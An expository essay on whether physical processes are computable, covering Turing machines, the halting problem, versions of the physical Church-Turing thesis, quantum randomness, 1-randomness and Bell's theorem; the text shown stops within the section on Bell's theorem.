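# Are physical processes computable? Quantum randomness, chaos and the limits of algorithmic models

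## What the claim says and what "computable" means

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians defined such a procedure exactly and proved that no such procedure can solve certain well-defined problems. They had in mind a person working with pencil and paper. Physicists and philosophers later asked whether physical processes stay within the same limits, so that a computer with unlimited time and memory could in principle reproduce what a storm or a decaying atom does. People who answer no usually cite the randomness of quantum theory and the limited precision of measurement.

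The part of quantum theory that matters here is short. A physicist describes a system by its quantum state, which for a given measurement amounts to a list of numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible result. While nobody measures the system and nothing outside disturbs it, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, and this change is deterministic: the state now fixes the state at every later time. Measurement works differently. It yields one result out of several, and the state supplies only the probability of each. The Born rule gives that probability as the squared size of the amplitude. Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, describe a measurement with three possible results whose amplitudes are 1/2, √2/2 and 1/2, so that the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A program can work out all six numbers. Each run of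 the experiment still produces just one of the three results, and nothing in the quantum state singles it out. (Hidden-variable theories add further properties, absent from the quantum state, that do fix the result.)

### The argument and four things it could mean

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Nothing in the state of a quantum system before a measurement determines which of the possible outcomes will occur.
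2. No measurement has infinite precision, so nobody ever has the exact starting data of a physical process.
3. An algorithm needs exact data to start from, and from the same data it always produces the same result.
4. Therefore no algorithm reproduces what nature does, and reality is not computable.

Longo (2012), in *Incomputability in Physics and Biology*, defends both physical premises. He argues that we can access physical processes only through measurement, that a classical measurement returns an interval rather than a point, and that a quantum measurement introduces its own randomness. The popular version of the claim relies only on the quantum premise. MIT Technology Review (2010) presented quantum events, such as whether a photon passes through an obstacle or bounces off it, as a source of randomness that no computer program can produce.

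The trouble sits in step 4, because "reality is not computable" can mean at least four things.

Calling a physical process uncomputable can mean that no program prints its exact sequence of outcomes, such as the results of one quantum measurement repeated forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a radioactive sample, with a 1 recorded for every time interval in which at least one atom decays and a 0 for every interval in which none does. If the decays are truly random, the infinite string is uncomputable with probability one.

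It can also mean that nobody can forecast the future. This is a claim about people and their data, and it may be true even of a process whose every step a computer could have calculated. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw this distinction explicitly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they do not hold that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They argue instead that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. Longo conflates the two ideas when he calls a computable process predictable by definition because one can write the program and run it in advance. That requires having the program and the data, and running the program faster than the process unfolds. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, show that the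 speed requirement alone can defeat a forecaster. Suppose a universal computer could always obtain the result of a computation in less time than the computation itself takes. It could then reach a given result faster than its own fastest program for that result, which is a contradiction. So even in a deterministic world with computable laws, some predictions made from inside that world arrive too late.

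Another claim, about the laws themselves, is that some equation of physics turns computable starting data into an uncomputable result without any element of chance. Calude and colleagues point out that determinism doesn't settle whether the laws or the initial conditions are computable, so a world could be fully deterministic and still be impossible for any program to compute.

The most ambitious meaning is that some physical device could compute an uncomputable function, which is called hypercomputation. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* raises this possibility for quantum processes. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) requires anyone who holds that no algorithm can simulate the universe to prove that hypercomputation occurs, by showing that nature must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. That requirement is right for the claim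 that nature outperforms computers at computing, but too demanding for the more modest claim that no program prints a particular string of random results.

Of the two premises, undetermined outcomes bear on the conclusions about outcome sequences and forecasts, while finite precision bears only on the one about forecasts. Neither premise supports the conclusion about equations, which take exact data and contain no chance, or the one about a device. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the empirical claim that a Turing machine can compute what physical systems do, or what they can be used to compute. It also has stronger and weaker versions. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three and reports that nobody knows which, if any, is true.

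### Turing machines and what they cannot do

A mathematical function pairs every input with exactly one output, whether or not there is a method for finding that output. An algorithm is a method that consists of a finite list of clear instructions, which someone can follow without needing insight or luck.

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) made the idea of an algorithm exact by describing an imaginary machine. In the version in Bédard's (2025) *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, the machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines each step from the current state and the scanned symbol. The head either writes a symbol or moves one cell left or right, and the machine enters a new state.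 When no rule applies, it halts. The input is the string on the tape at the start, and the output is the string under the head at the end. A function from whole numbers (or finite strings) to whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine calculates its value for every input.

Logicians trust Turing's definition because every other serious attempt to define "algorithm", including Church's, has picked out exactly the same functions. Modern programming languages can compute exactly these functions too, given unlimited memory, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable below. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other if it has that machine's table of rules as input.

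A counting argument proves that most functions are not computable. A program is a table of rules written as a finite text, and we can turn any finite text into a whole number. Turing, for example, encoded his machine for printing 010101… without end as a number of 47 digits. All programs therefore fit into one numbered list, but no such list can contain every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. Given any list of these functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, we can define a new function g by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. For every n, g differs from fₙ at the input n, so g is not on the list. There are thus countably many programs and uncountably many functions, so nearly all functions have no program. The argument doesn't show whether anything in nature corresponds to a function without a program.

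It also gives no example, but the halting problem provides one. The problem is to determine, from the text of any program and an input, whether the program will stop or run forever on that input. If a program H could do this correctly in every case, we could use it to build another program, D. D takes the text p of a program and calls H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. If H reports that p stops, D enters an endless loop. If H reports that p runs forever, D stops. D is itself a program with a text, d, so we can run D on d. If D stops on d, H must have reported that it stops, in which case D loops. If D runs forever on d, H must have reported that it runs forever, in which case D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

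The halting problem is thus undecidable, meaning that no single program correctly answers every one of these yes-or-no questions. As Bédard notes, half of the problem is easy, because running a program that stops will eventually show that it does. But no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with this theorem, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such statements and examines whether he deserves the credit. In 1936 he proved a result about a related but different question, showing that no general process can determine whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.

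### From a process to a function

Computability is a property of functions, so we can ask whether a physical process such as a waterfall is computable only after describing it as a function. This means deciding what counts as the input and the output, and how to write both as numbers or strings.

Longo describes what this requires of a classical system. An experimenter measures the system at a fixed time and assigns a rational number x to the interval that the instrument returns. The process runs, and a second measurement at a fixed later time gives a number y. The process defines a function only if it returns the same y whenever it starts on the same x. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, fails this test. When it is restarted within the interval that x stands for, a thermal fluctuation too small for the instrument to detect sends it to a different y. Longo concludes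 that most physical processes "do not define a mathematical function", and he criticizes those who infer from a failure of computability that nature must be computing something uncomputable.

Choosing a different output avoids his obstacle. In the three-result measurement described earlier, if the input is the system's preparation and the output is the result of a single run, there is no function, because the same preparation gives different results. If the output is instead the three probabilities, there is a function, and the Born rule gives it. There is also a function if the input is the number of the run and the output is that run's result. This function is the outcome sequence of one particular history, which nobody can restart to check. The apparatus is the same in all three cases, so whether the measurement is computable has no answer until one chooses the input and output.

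The encoding needs the same scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock warming in the morning sun through four successive temperatures. If we label the first and third 0 and the other two 1, the rock has produced 0101, the output of a simple circuit that keeps flipping a bit, but few people would conclude that the rock is a computer. An encoding can even contain the answer to the halting problem. Suppose we number all pairs of program and input so that those that halt get even numbers and the rest get odd ones. The last digit of a pair's number then shows whether that program halts on that input. Such a numbering exists, but no program can produce it, so the uncomputable step is now in the encoding. Encodings must therefore be computable too, or the question loses its point.

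Using a process to compute requires still more. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) requires that one can observe a record of the input, observe the output, and observe that the calculation has finished. A radioactive sample meets none of these conditions in any useful sense, because nobody can give it an input. *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction*, a forum post, places a Turing machine with a source of random numbers in the same mathematical class as one with a device that answers halting questions, but grants that the two are very different physically. They are also very different mathematically if "compute" keeps its meaning, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "doing more is not the same as computing more." The halting device returns the right answer to a question that the user chose, whereas the random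 source only returns a digit.

### Why single events and finite records are always computable

We can define a function f by whether one unstable atom decayed before noon yesterday. If it did, f(n) = 1 for every whole number n. If it did not, f(n) = 0 for every n. We assume the decay was as undetermined as anything in physics. Is f computable?

The function f is computable. Either f is the constant function 1, and the program "print 1" computes it, or f is the constant function 0, and "print 0" does. The definition requires only that some program be correct for every input, and one of these two is, even though nobody may know which if nobody observed the atom. Choosing an atom that has yet to decay doesn't change this. One may hold that f has no definite values until the specified time, but f will be constant whether or not the atom decays by then.

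Calude and colleagues discuss the same trick with a mathematical unknown in place of the atom, in an example from the mathematician Douglas Bridges. The function returns 1 for every input if the Continuum Hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The Continuum Hypothesis is a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, so nobody can learn from those axioms which constant is right. By classical logic, the function is still computable. Calude and colleagues find this paradoxical and take it as a sign that the standard theory does not match computational practice. They consider admitting only functions with an algorithm that provably stops on every input. That restriction would not exclude the example, because "print 1" and "print 0" both provably stop. Excluding it would mean requiring that somebody knows the right program, and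 "uncomputable" would then describe the state of our knowledge, which is a matter of forecasting.

Any finite record, whether of one atom or a million, can be printed by a program that contains the whole record. Similarly, Bédard notes that every finite set of numbers is decidable, because the algorithm can include the full list. The same is true of the halting problem when it is restricted to programs of fewer than a thousand characters, run without input. A finite table of correct answers exists, and a program containing that table decides every case, even though there is no general method for producing such tables. Undecidability and uncomputability can arise only when there are infinitely many inputs.

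A quantum experiment only ever produces a finite string of outcomes. Agüero Trejo and colleagues observe that adding a finite string to the front of an infinite sequence, or removing one, never changes whether the sequence is computable, so the recorded data cannot settle the question. Statistical tests do not help either. Their example is the sequence formed by writing out all binary strings in order of length, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. In the long run every digit, pair and longer block appears as often as it would in fair coin tosses, yet a few lines of code can generate the sequence. The claim that outcome sequences are uncomputable is therefore about what would happen if the measurements went on forever, and most of its support has to come from theory.

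Longo reaches the same point starting from deterministic processes. If a process is stable enough to define a function, and the accessible world is finite, then all its inputs and outputs fit into a finite list, which is itself a program. He doubts the second condition, asking by whose measure the world is finite. If both conditions hold, he suggests it is better to ask whether the program can be made shorter. Applied to infinite sequences, this question leads to 1-randomness, a stricter notion than uncomputability. A sequence is 1-random if no program compresses its initial segments by more than a fixed number of bits.

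### Computable real numbers and real functions

Physical theories mostly use real numbers for time, position and energy, and a real number can have infinitely many digits, so no program could read or print them all. One response is that physics could do without real numbers. nLab's *computable physics*, an entry in an online research wiki, quotes the observation that whole numbers suffice for anything a laboratory measures, because every reading has finitely many digits. But the equations still use real numbers, so we need a definition of computability that covers the reals to ask what the equations do to computable data.

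A computable real number is one for which a single program can give an approximation within any requested error. For √2, such a program can return a fraction within a millionth of the true value, or within a billionth if it runs longer. Turing defined these numbers by their digits, which yields the same class, and showed that it includes π, e and many other familiar constants. By the counting argument, most real numbers are not computable. One uncomputable number, χ, is defined by numbering all pairs of program and input and setting the nth binary digit to 1 if the nth pair halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program that could approximate χ within any requested error would solve the halting problem.

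A computable function of a real variable is defined in the same way, through approximations. For any requested error in the output, a program must work out how accurate an approximation of the input it needs, then use it to compute the output within that error. For example, to compute x² within 1/1000 for x between 0 and 1, the program can take a fraction y between 0 and 1 that lies within 1/2000 of x, and square it. The error is |x − y| times (x + y), which is at most 1/2000 times 2, or 1/1000.

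No program can compute the function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x. If the input is exactly 0, even very fine approximations can't rule out that it is a tiny negative number. The program must answer after finitely many approximations, and some negative number would have produced the same ones, so the answer will be wrong for either that number or 0. The same reasoning shows that every computable real function is continuous.

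All the definitions of computability agree over the whole numbers but, as Longo stresses, they differ over the reals. The approximation approach grew out of work by Lacombe and Grzegorczyk in the 1950s. Blum, Shub and Smale proposed a rival approach, based on hypothetical machines that add, multiply and compare real numbers exactly, in single steps. Such a machine can decide any set of whole numbers, including the halting set, because the digits of one real constant built into it can encode all the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that there is no evidence that any physical system can handle exact real values in this way.

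For equations, the same article calls a solution computable if its values are always computable real numbers when the initial conditions are. This is a weaker condition than being a computable function. The function that jumps from 0 to 1 meets it because both values are computable numbers, even though no program can calculate the function from approximations to x.

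## The thesis that a computer could simulate every physical process

The physical Church-Turing thesis is named after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, but neither of them asserted it. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by following fixed rules, and Church and Turing made a claim about what such a person could calculate. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealized human computer can. Turing argued for this from the limits on a human computer, who takes in a bounded number of symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, moves only a bounded distance along the paper between glances, and has finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can imitate any calculation within those limits, step by step.

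Turing's argument rests on facts about people, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about storms or atoms. It doesn't cover all machines either. Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing's, pointed out that a machine could print any number of symbols at once, which no clerk can do. A claim about physical systems needs support from physics. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, argues that we can build calculators only because the laws of physics happen to permit physical models of addition and multiplication. It is logically possible that under other laws no device could add, or that some device could compute functions that no Turing machine can.

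### Bold and modest forms

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a bold form of the thesis, that every physical process is computable, from a modest form, that every function a physical system can be used to compute is computable. He defends only the modest form, because he thinks the bold one no longer addresses the concern behind the original thesis, which was what someone can find out by following a procedure. He therefore adds a usability constraint: a process counts as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the desired values of a function. He argues that nobody has shown that any proposed counterexample meets this constraint.

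If the endless record of the radioactive sample described earlier is truly random, it refutes any bold thesis that covers exact outcomes. It doesn't refute the modest thesis, because nobody can give the sample an input. But people who say that reality is not computable are usually denying the bold thesis, so defending the modest one doesn't answer them.

*The Church-Turing Thesis* adds a "super-bold" form, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of a physical system's behavior, including the answers to questions about its unlimited future. This is stronger than the claim that a computer can simulate the system, because a program can reproduce every move of a physical Turing machine, but no program can determine in every case whether such a machine will ever halt. The article finds no evidence that the super-bold form is false in the actual universe, but considers it premature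 to call it true. It also grants that an endless supply of random digits would make it false.

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving such choices unstated. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (Ziegler, 2008) proposes a separate thesis for each physical theory, with the encoding of inputs and outputs specified, instead of one thesis about "nature". This suits the way the thesis could be tested. Deutsch notes that no experiment can directly rule out every program that might simulate a system, because there are infinitely many programs to try. A well-tested theory that contradicts the thesis would refute it indirectly, much as such a theory could refute the conservation of energy.

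### Wolfram's and Deutsch's principles

Two influential versions of the bold form appeared in 1985. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram 1985) claims that universal computers are as powerful as any physically realizable system and can therefore simulate every such system. Wolfram says this holds if every physical system has a finite density of information, information travels at a finite rate, and space has finitely many dimensions. He offers no proof, but these conditions should help because a bounded region then has finitely many states, and over a short time only finitely many neighboring regions can affect it. His main examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together by a rule that depends only on nearby cells.

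Deutsch's principle is that a universal computing machine operating by "finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system. Finitely realizable systems include any object on which someone could experiment. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps of some minimum duration, only a finite part of it moves in each step, that motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. A simulation is perfect if every possible measurement has the same outcome probabilities on the machine as on the original system. Random quantum outcomes are therefore no counterexample to the principle, because the machine only has to produce outputs with the right probabilities, which is called sampling, and need not reproduce any particular run.

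Classical physics violates the thesis that a computer could perfectly simulate every physical process, because its positions and speeds vary continuously. A Turing machine accepts only finite inputs, of which there are countably many, whereas a classical system has a continuum of possible states. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* gives the example of a particle that moves along a line at 3 meters per second. If the particle starts at x, its position after t seconds is x + 3t. That is a computable real function, but most values of x have no finite description, so nobody can enter them into a Turing machine. This rules out exact simulation, but it doesn't show that classical motion produces anything uncomputable.

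Deutsch was not troubled by the violation, because classical physics is false. He designed a universal quantum computer to replace the Turing machine and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real, finite system that loses energy to its surroundings. It could simulate ideal isolated systems to any desired accuracy, though not perfectly. It computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, so his principle does not support hypercomputation.

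### Gandy's derivation from limits on size and speed

Wolfram and Deutsch stated their principles as conjectures about physics. In 1980, Gandy had tried to derive a thesis of this kind for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices from four principles, which Copeland and Shagrir set out in *Physical Computation*. First, a device has a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. Second, there is a bound on how deeply its states nest parts within parts. Third, every state consists of basic parts of a bounded number of types. Fourth, each part of the next state depends only on a bounded portion of the present one. Gandy called this last principle local causation and based it on two physical limits: a device's parts have a minimum size, and influences between them can't travel faster than light. From the four principles he proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever such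 a device calculates, even if arbitrarily many parts change at once.

Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate the argument in terms of space and time:

1. Divide space into equal cubes. Assume that a finite region has only finitely many possible states and that space is the same everywhere. All cubes then share one finite list of states.
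2. Assume that at the start, and at every later time, all but finitely many cubes are in an inactive state. A finite list then describes the state of the whole universe, and a whole number can encode the list.
3. Assume that influences have a maximum speed. Over a short enough interval, the new state of a cube depends only on its own old state and those of the 26 cubes that touch it.
4. Assume that the laws are the same at all places and times. A single table then gives the new state of any cube for every combination of the 27 old states. If a cube has two possible states, the table has 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million.
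5. A program that contains this table can update all the active cubes and their neighbors, and can repeat this as often as required. The state of the universe after k intervals is therefore a computable function of k.

The proof works because a program can contain any finite table, and the limits on density and speed make this table finite. Arrighi and Dowek drop the assumptions one at a time to show that the proof needs each of them. If the laws could vary from place to place, cube number i could flip a bit exactly when program number i halts, and an observer could read off the answers after one interval. Laws that varied over time could do the same at step i. If one cube could hold any whole number, the table would be infinite and could be uncomputable. Without a speed limit, a law could respond at once to a whole row of i marked cubes and flip a bit at the end of the row exactly when program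 i halts. An infinite active region could contain all the answers from the start.

Gandy supported his principles with a similar result. If almost any of them is weakened, he wrote, every function becomes calculable, which he seems to have considered absurd. Copeland and Shagrir disagree that this is absurd, because what a device can compute always depends on its resources, and which resources exist is a question for physics. They are right that Gandy's result cannot show that nature obeys the principles. They imagine two machines that share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If the intervals between the machines' steps follow an uncomputable pattern, the sequence on the tape can be uncomputable too, although each machine just repeats itself. They also object that Gandy's notion of determinism is too narrow, because it requires each state to follow from the one immediately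 before and so excludes hypothetical machines that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Physics supports some of Gandy's assumptions but not others. Relativity supplies the speed limit that local causation needs. Newtonian mechanics has no such limit, since it allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and Gandy said he was sorry that local causation failed there. The assumption of finitely many states contradicts quantum theory. Even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, with two possible measurement results, has a continuum of states, because its two amplitudes can take any values whose squared sizes add up to 1. So Gandy's theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to a quantum world.

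### The quantum version

The basic postulates of quantum theory do not by themselves guarantee computability. They allow an unmeasured system to evolve by any unitary operator, which is a reversible transformation that keeps the total probability at 1. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* uses this freedom to construct operators that would compute uncomputable functions. One such operator takes a program number i and a bit b, leaves i unchanged, and flips b exactly when program i halts. Applying it twice restores b, so it is reversible, and the postulates do not forbid it.

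Arrighi and Dowek exclude such operators by adapting Gandy's assumptions. Bounded density now means that a measurement on a finite region has only finitely many possible results, even though the region has a continuum of states. The amplitudes must belong to a restricted set of numbers, such as those that arithmetic can produce from fractions and √2. The speed limit now applies to what an observer could detect, so after a short interval the probabilities for measurements on a region depend only on the earlier state of that region and its immediate surroundings. The evolution must also be unitary.

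Gandy's method of updating the whole universe from a local table fails when regions are entangled. Separate descriptions of two entangled regions leave out the correlations between them, so updating each region by itself would lose those correlations. A theorem by Arrighi, Nesme and Werner solves this problem. Suppose every cell has a spare copy, and we run the evolution backwards for one interval, swap one cell with its spare, and run the evolution forwards again. Because influences have a maximum speed, the net effect is confined to the spare and the cell's neighborhood, and a finite matrix describes it. The same matrix works for every cell. Applying it wherever there is activity, together with swaps between cells and spares, reproduces one interval of the full evolution. A program can do this arithmetic exactly, so the quantum state after k intervals is a computable function of k.

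The theorem covers the quantum state, and therefore the probabilities that the Born rule derives from it, but not the results of measurements. A sequence of outcomes could therefore be uncomputable without contradicting the theorem. Extending the theorem to laws that are themselves random is not straightforward. Arrighi and Dowek describe a law under which two cells at distance i each produce a fair random bit, and the two bits are correlated exactly when i belongs to an undecidable set. Neither bit is informative alone, but comparing them over many repetitions would show whether i belongs to the set. Arrighi and Dowek suspect that their version of the speed limit is too weak for random laws.

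The restriction on amplitudes matters as much as the limit on density. If a law contained an uncomputable number as an amplitude, an experimenter could estimate that number ever more closely by repeating a measurement, and no Turing machine could do the same, even with a source of random digits. Arrighi and Dowek allow some freedom in the choice of numbers but require them to be computable. The theorem therefore assumes, but does not prove, that the constants in the laws are computable.

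The limit on density is also in doubt, because in standard quantum theory even one particle on a line has an infinite-dimensional state space. Arrighi and Dowek ask whether the limit is compatible with modern physics, and whether one can divide space into cells without favoring some directions. *The Dirac Quantum Automaton* (2012) accepts a version of Deutsch's principle, in which a finite quantum algorithm can perfectly simulate every finite experiment. It concludes that, if this is true, bosons can be only an approximate, large-scale notion. Bosons are particles, such as photons, any number of which can share one state. Keeping the thesis in this exact form therefore requires revising the standard theory of light.

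### Models with many possible histories

Gandy's theorem and its quantum version both describe a system as a single state that changes over time. Szudzik (2010), in *The Computable Universe Hypothesis*, does not require this. His models consist of a set of possible states, each labeled by a whole number, and a function for every observable quantity, including time, that gives its value in each state. A model is computable if a program can decide which numbers label states and all these functions are computable. The hypothesis is that the universe has a computable model.

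Radioactive decay then counts as computable. Szudzik considers one atom of nitrogen-13 in a detector that shows 0 until the atom decays and 1 from then on. Someone reads the detector once per half-life, the time in which the atom has an even chance of decaying. After two readings, the record is 00, 01 or 11. The model has four states at the second reading, two of them with the record 11, because a decay in the first half-life is twice as likely as one in the second. If all four are equally likely, the detector shows 1 at that reading with probability 3/4, as standard theory predicts. A short program can generate the states for every time.

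The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had earlier proposed the stricter hypothesis that a computable function determines a system's later state from its initial state and the elapsed time. He could not fit radioactive decay into this scheme because the same initial state can lead to different later states.

The two hypotheses differ over whether the range of possible histories or the history that actually happens must be computable. For a single atom the difference hardly matters, because every possible record is either a run of 0s followed by 1s or 0s forever, and all of these are computable. The difference is clear for the "noisy" detector in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, which can read 0 or 1 at any moment regardless of its earlier readings. The model is trivial to compute because every finite string is a possible record. But its endless histories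 include every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and nearly all of those are uncomputable. One of them lists the answers to the halting problem. An uncomputable actual history would refute the hypothesis on Rosen's reading but not on Szudzik's.

Szudzik's hypothesis therefore answers the claim that randomness rules out a computable description of physics, but not the claim that no program prints the actual outcome sequence. It is also consistent with the modest thesis. A noisy detector might happen to give all the right answers about halting, but nobody could rely on it, because it could equally have given different ones.

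Szudzik represents the probabilities of quantum measurements by counting equally likely states, so his method can give exact values only for probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. If an experimenter prepares an electron's spin in one direction and measures it at 60 degrees to that direction, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and a few states suffice. At 45 degrees, the larger probability is (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. No finite number of states gives this value exactly, so a model of this type would have to approximate it.

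Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, and later the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin went further, arguing that the universe is itself a computation. Both modeled it as a cellular automaton in which each cell is a unit of space and each update a unit of time. Computable physical laws would not be enough to prove them right, since a program can calculate a planet's orbit without the planet being a computer. No one has fully succeeded in rewriting the known laws as a cellular automaton either. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* identifies two obstacles, the non-deterministic models of quantum electrodynamics and the treatment of time in general relativity. If the universe were a deterministic automaton that began from a finite pattern, a program could simulate it from the beginning and output the result of every measurement, and quantum randomness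 would be only apparent.

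## Endless runs of quantum outcomes, and whether a hidden algorithm could produce them

The Born rule gives a short argument that no program prints an endless sequence of quantum outcomes. Suppose a quantum coin, a measurement with two equally likely results, 0 and 1, is tossed repeatedly, each time on a freshly prepared system. Any one sequence fixed in advance, such as the binary digits of π, matches the first toss with probability 1/2, the first two tosses with probability 1/4, and the first n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 100 tosses, this is less than one in 10³⁰. An endless match requires a match for every n, so its probability is smaller than every 2⁻ⁿ and must be 0.

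There are infinitely many computable sequences, so we also have to check that their tiny chances of matching the run don't add up to a positive probability. We can bound the sum by putting all programs in one numbered list. For any whole number m, the run matches the sequence from program 1 for the first m + 1 tosses with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, the sequence from program 2 for the first m + 2 tosses with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾, and so on down the list. The chance that at least one of these matches occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is 2⁻ᵐ. If some program prints the whole run, one of these matches must occur, so the probability that the run is computable is also at most 2⁻ᵐ. Since m can be as large as we like, that probability is 0, and the run is uncomputable with probability 1.

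The calculation multiplies the probabilities of single tosses, which assumes that the tosses are independent. Landsman (2020) shows in *Indeterminism and Undecidability* that quantum theory gives the same probabilities when the whole run is treated as one large measurement. Real devices are never quite fair. The physicist Renato Renner told Nanowerk (2026) that "it is almost impossible to create a perfect coin or a perfect die", and his colleague Andreas Wallraff added that photons reflecting from beam splitters can also show a bias. Bias doesn't make the outcomes computable, however. If the likelier result has probability 0.6, no fixed sequence matches n tosses with a probability above 0.6ⁿ, which also shrinks to 0 as n grows.

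### Incompressible strings and 1-randomness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π. There are 2ᴺ strings of length N but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so N tosses of a fair coin have less than a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a string that compresses by more than 10 bits. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

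An infinite sequence is 1-random if there is some fixed number c such that, for every N, the first N digits have a complexity of at least N − c. Complexity here is measured using programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Computable sequences fall far short of this standard. A program can print the first million digits of one using only the rule for the sequence and the number one million, and that number takes only 20 bits to write. Some uncomputable sequences also fail to be 1-random. One example is the sequence made by inserting a 0 after every digit of χ, the uncomputable number whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. No program can print this whole sequence, but every long initial segment compresses to half its length or less.

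The logician Per Martin-Löf proved that fair coin tosses produce a 1-random sequence with probability 1, and Landsman applies the theorem to the quantum coin. But if 60 percent of the biased coin's results are 0, a program can compress the run by giving the more common patterns shorter codes, so the run is not 1-random in this sense, though it is still uncomputable.

Digit statistics can't establish either property, as the computable list of all binary strings shows. Its base-ten counterpart is Champernowne's number, 0123456789101112…, the whole numbers written one after another. Both sequences are Borel normal, meaning that all blocks of digits of the same length occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians conjecture that π is Borel normal too, and billions of its digits are consistent with this. Since every 1-random sequence is Borel normal, skewed statistics would at least count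 against 1-randomness.

Mathematical proof doesn't help much either. Gregory Chaitin showed that every sound formal theory of mathematics has a number C such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above C. Suppose a theory could prove such statements for numbers as large as we like. We could then write a program that searches the theory's theorems for one stating that some string has a complexity above one billion, and prints that string. The program contains only a search routine and the number one billion, perhaps a few thousand bits in total, so the string's complexity would be a few thousand at most and the theorem would be false. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but any such theory can prove this for only finitely many of them.

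### What probability one leaves open

An event with probability 1 can fail to happen. An endless run of zeros has probability 0, but so does every other individual sequence, including the one that occurs. Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Causality*, make the same point about finite runs, noting that nobody would call a million zeros random, yet a million fair tosses could produce them. Because of these exceptions, Landsman (2019), in *Randomness?*, proposes that physicists treat the ban on faster-than-light signaling as a statistical law, like the second law of thermodynamics. A separate argument, based on the claim that some quantum quantities are value indefinite (have no value before measurement), is meant to rule out the exceptions.

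Every real run is finite, and any finite record is computable, so we can only ask how long a program must be to print it. For a million fair tosses, the chance that some program shorter than 999,900 bits prints the record is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The argument also assumes that the Born rule's probabilities describe how the results arise. Someone who suspects a hidden algorithm will say that they only express our ignorance of it, like the probabilities a gambler assigns to a programmed slot machine. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to search for such an algorithm, provided the experimenter has two endless sequences and a promise that one is computable and the other comes from fair coin tosses. She runs all programs side by side, gradually giving each more time. When a program of length L has printed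 kL digits, she compares them with the start of both sequences and stops if they match either one. The search ends because some program generates the computable sequence. A false match is unlikely, because there are at most 2ᴸ programs of length L and each matches the first kL fair tosses with probability 2⁻ᵏᴸ. Summed over all lengths, the probability of error is of the order of 2⁻ᵏ.

Without the promise, the search might never end. An experimenter could in principle discover a hidden algorithm this way, but could not rule one out, however long the search failed.

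### Bell's theorem and the deterministic theories that survive it

John Bell's theorem of 1964 does exclude some hidden algorithms. One version of it describes a game in which Alice and Bob, who are far apart, each receive one particle of an entangled pair. In every round, each chooses setting 0 or setting 1, measures, and gets a result of 0 or 1. They win if their results agree, unless both chose setting 1, in which case they win if their results differ.

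Suppose that hidden properties fix the results in advance, x₀ and x₁ for Alice's two settings and y₀ and y₁ for Bob's. To win with every combination of settings, Alice and Bob need x₀ = y₀, x₀ = y₁, x₁ = y₀ and x₁ ≠ y₁. The first three conditions make all four results equal, which contradicts the last. Predetermined results can therefore win with at most three of the four combinations, or 75 percent of the time if the settings are random. Physicists call such a limit a Bell inequality. Quantum theory predicts a success rate of up to about 85 percent, and experimenters have exceeded the 75 percent limit many times.

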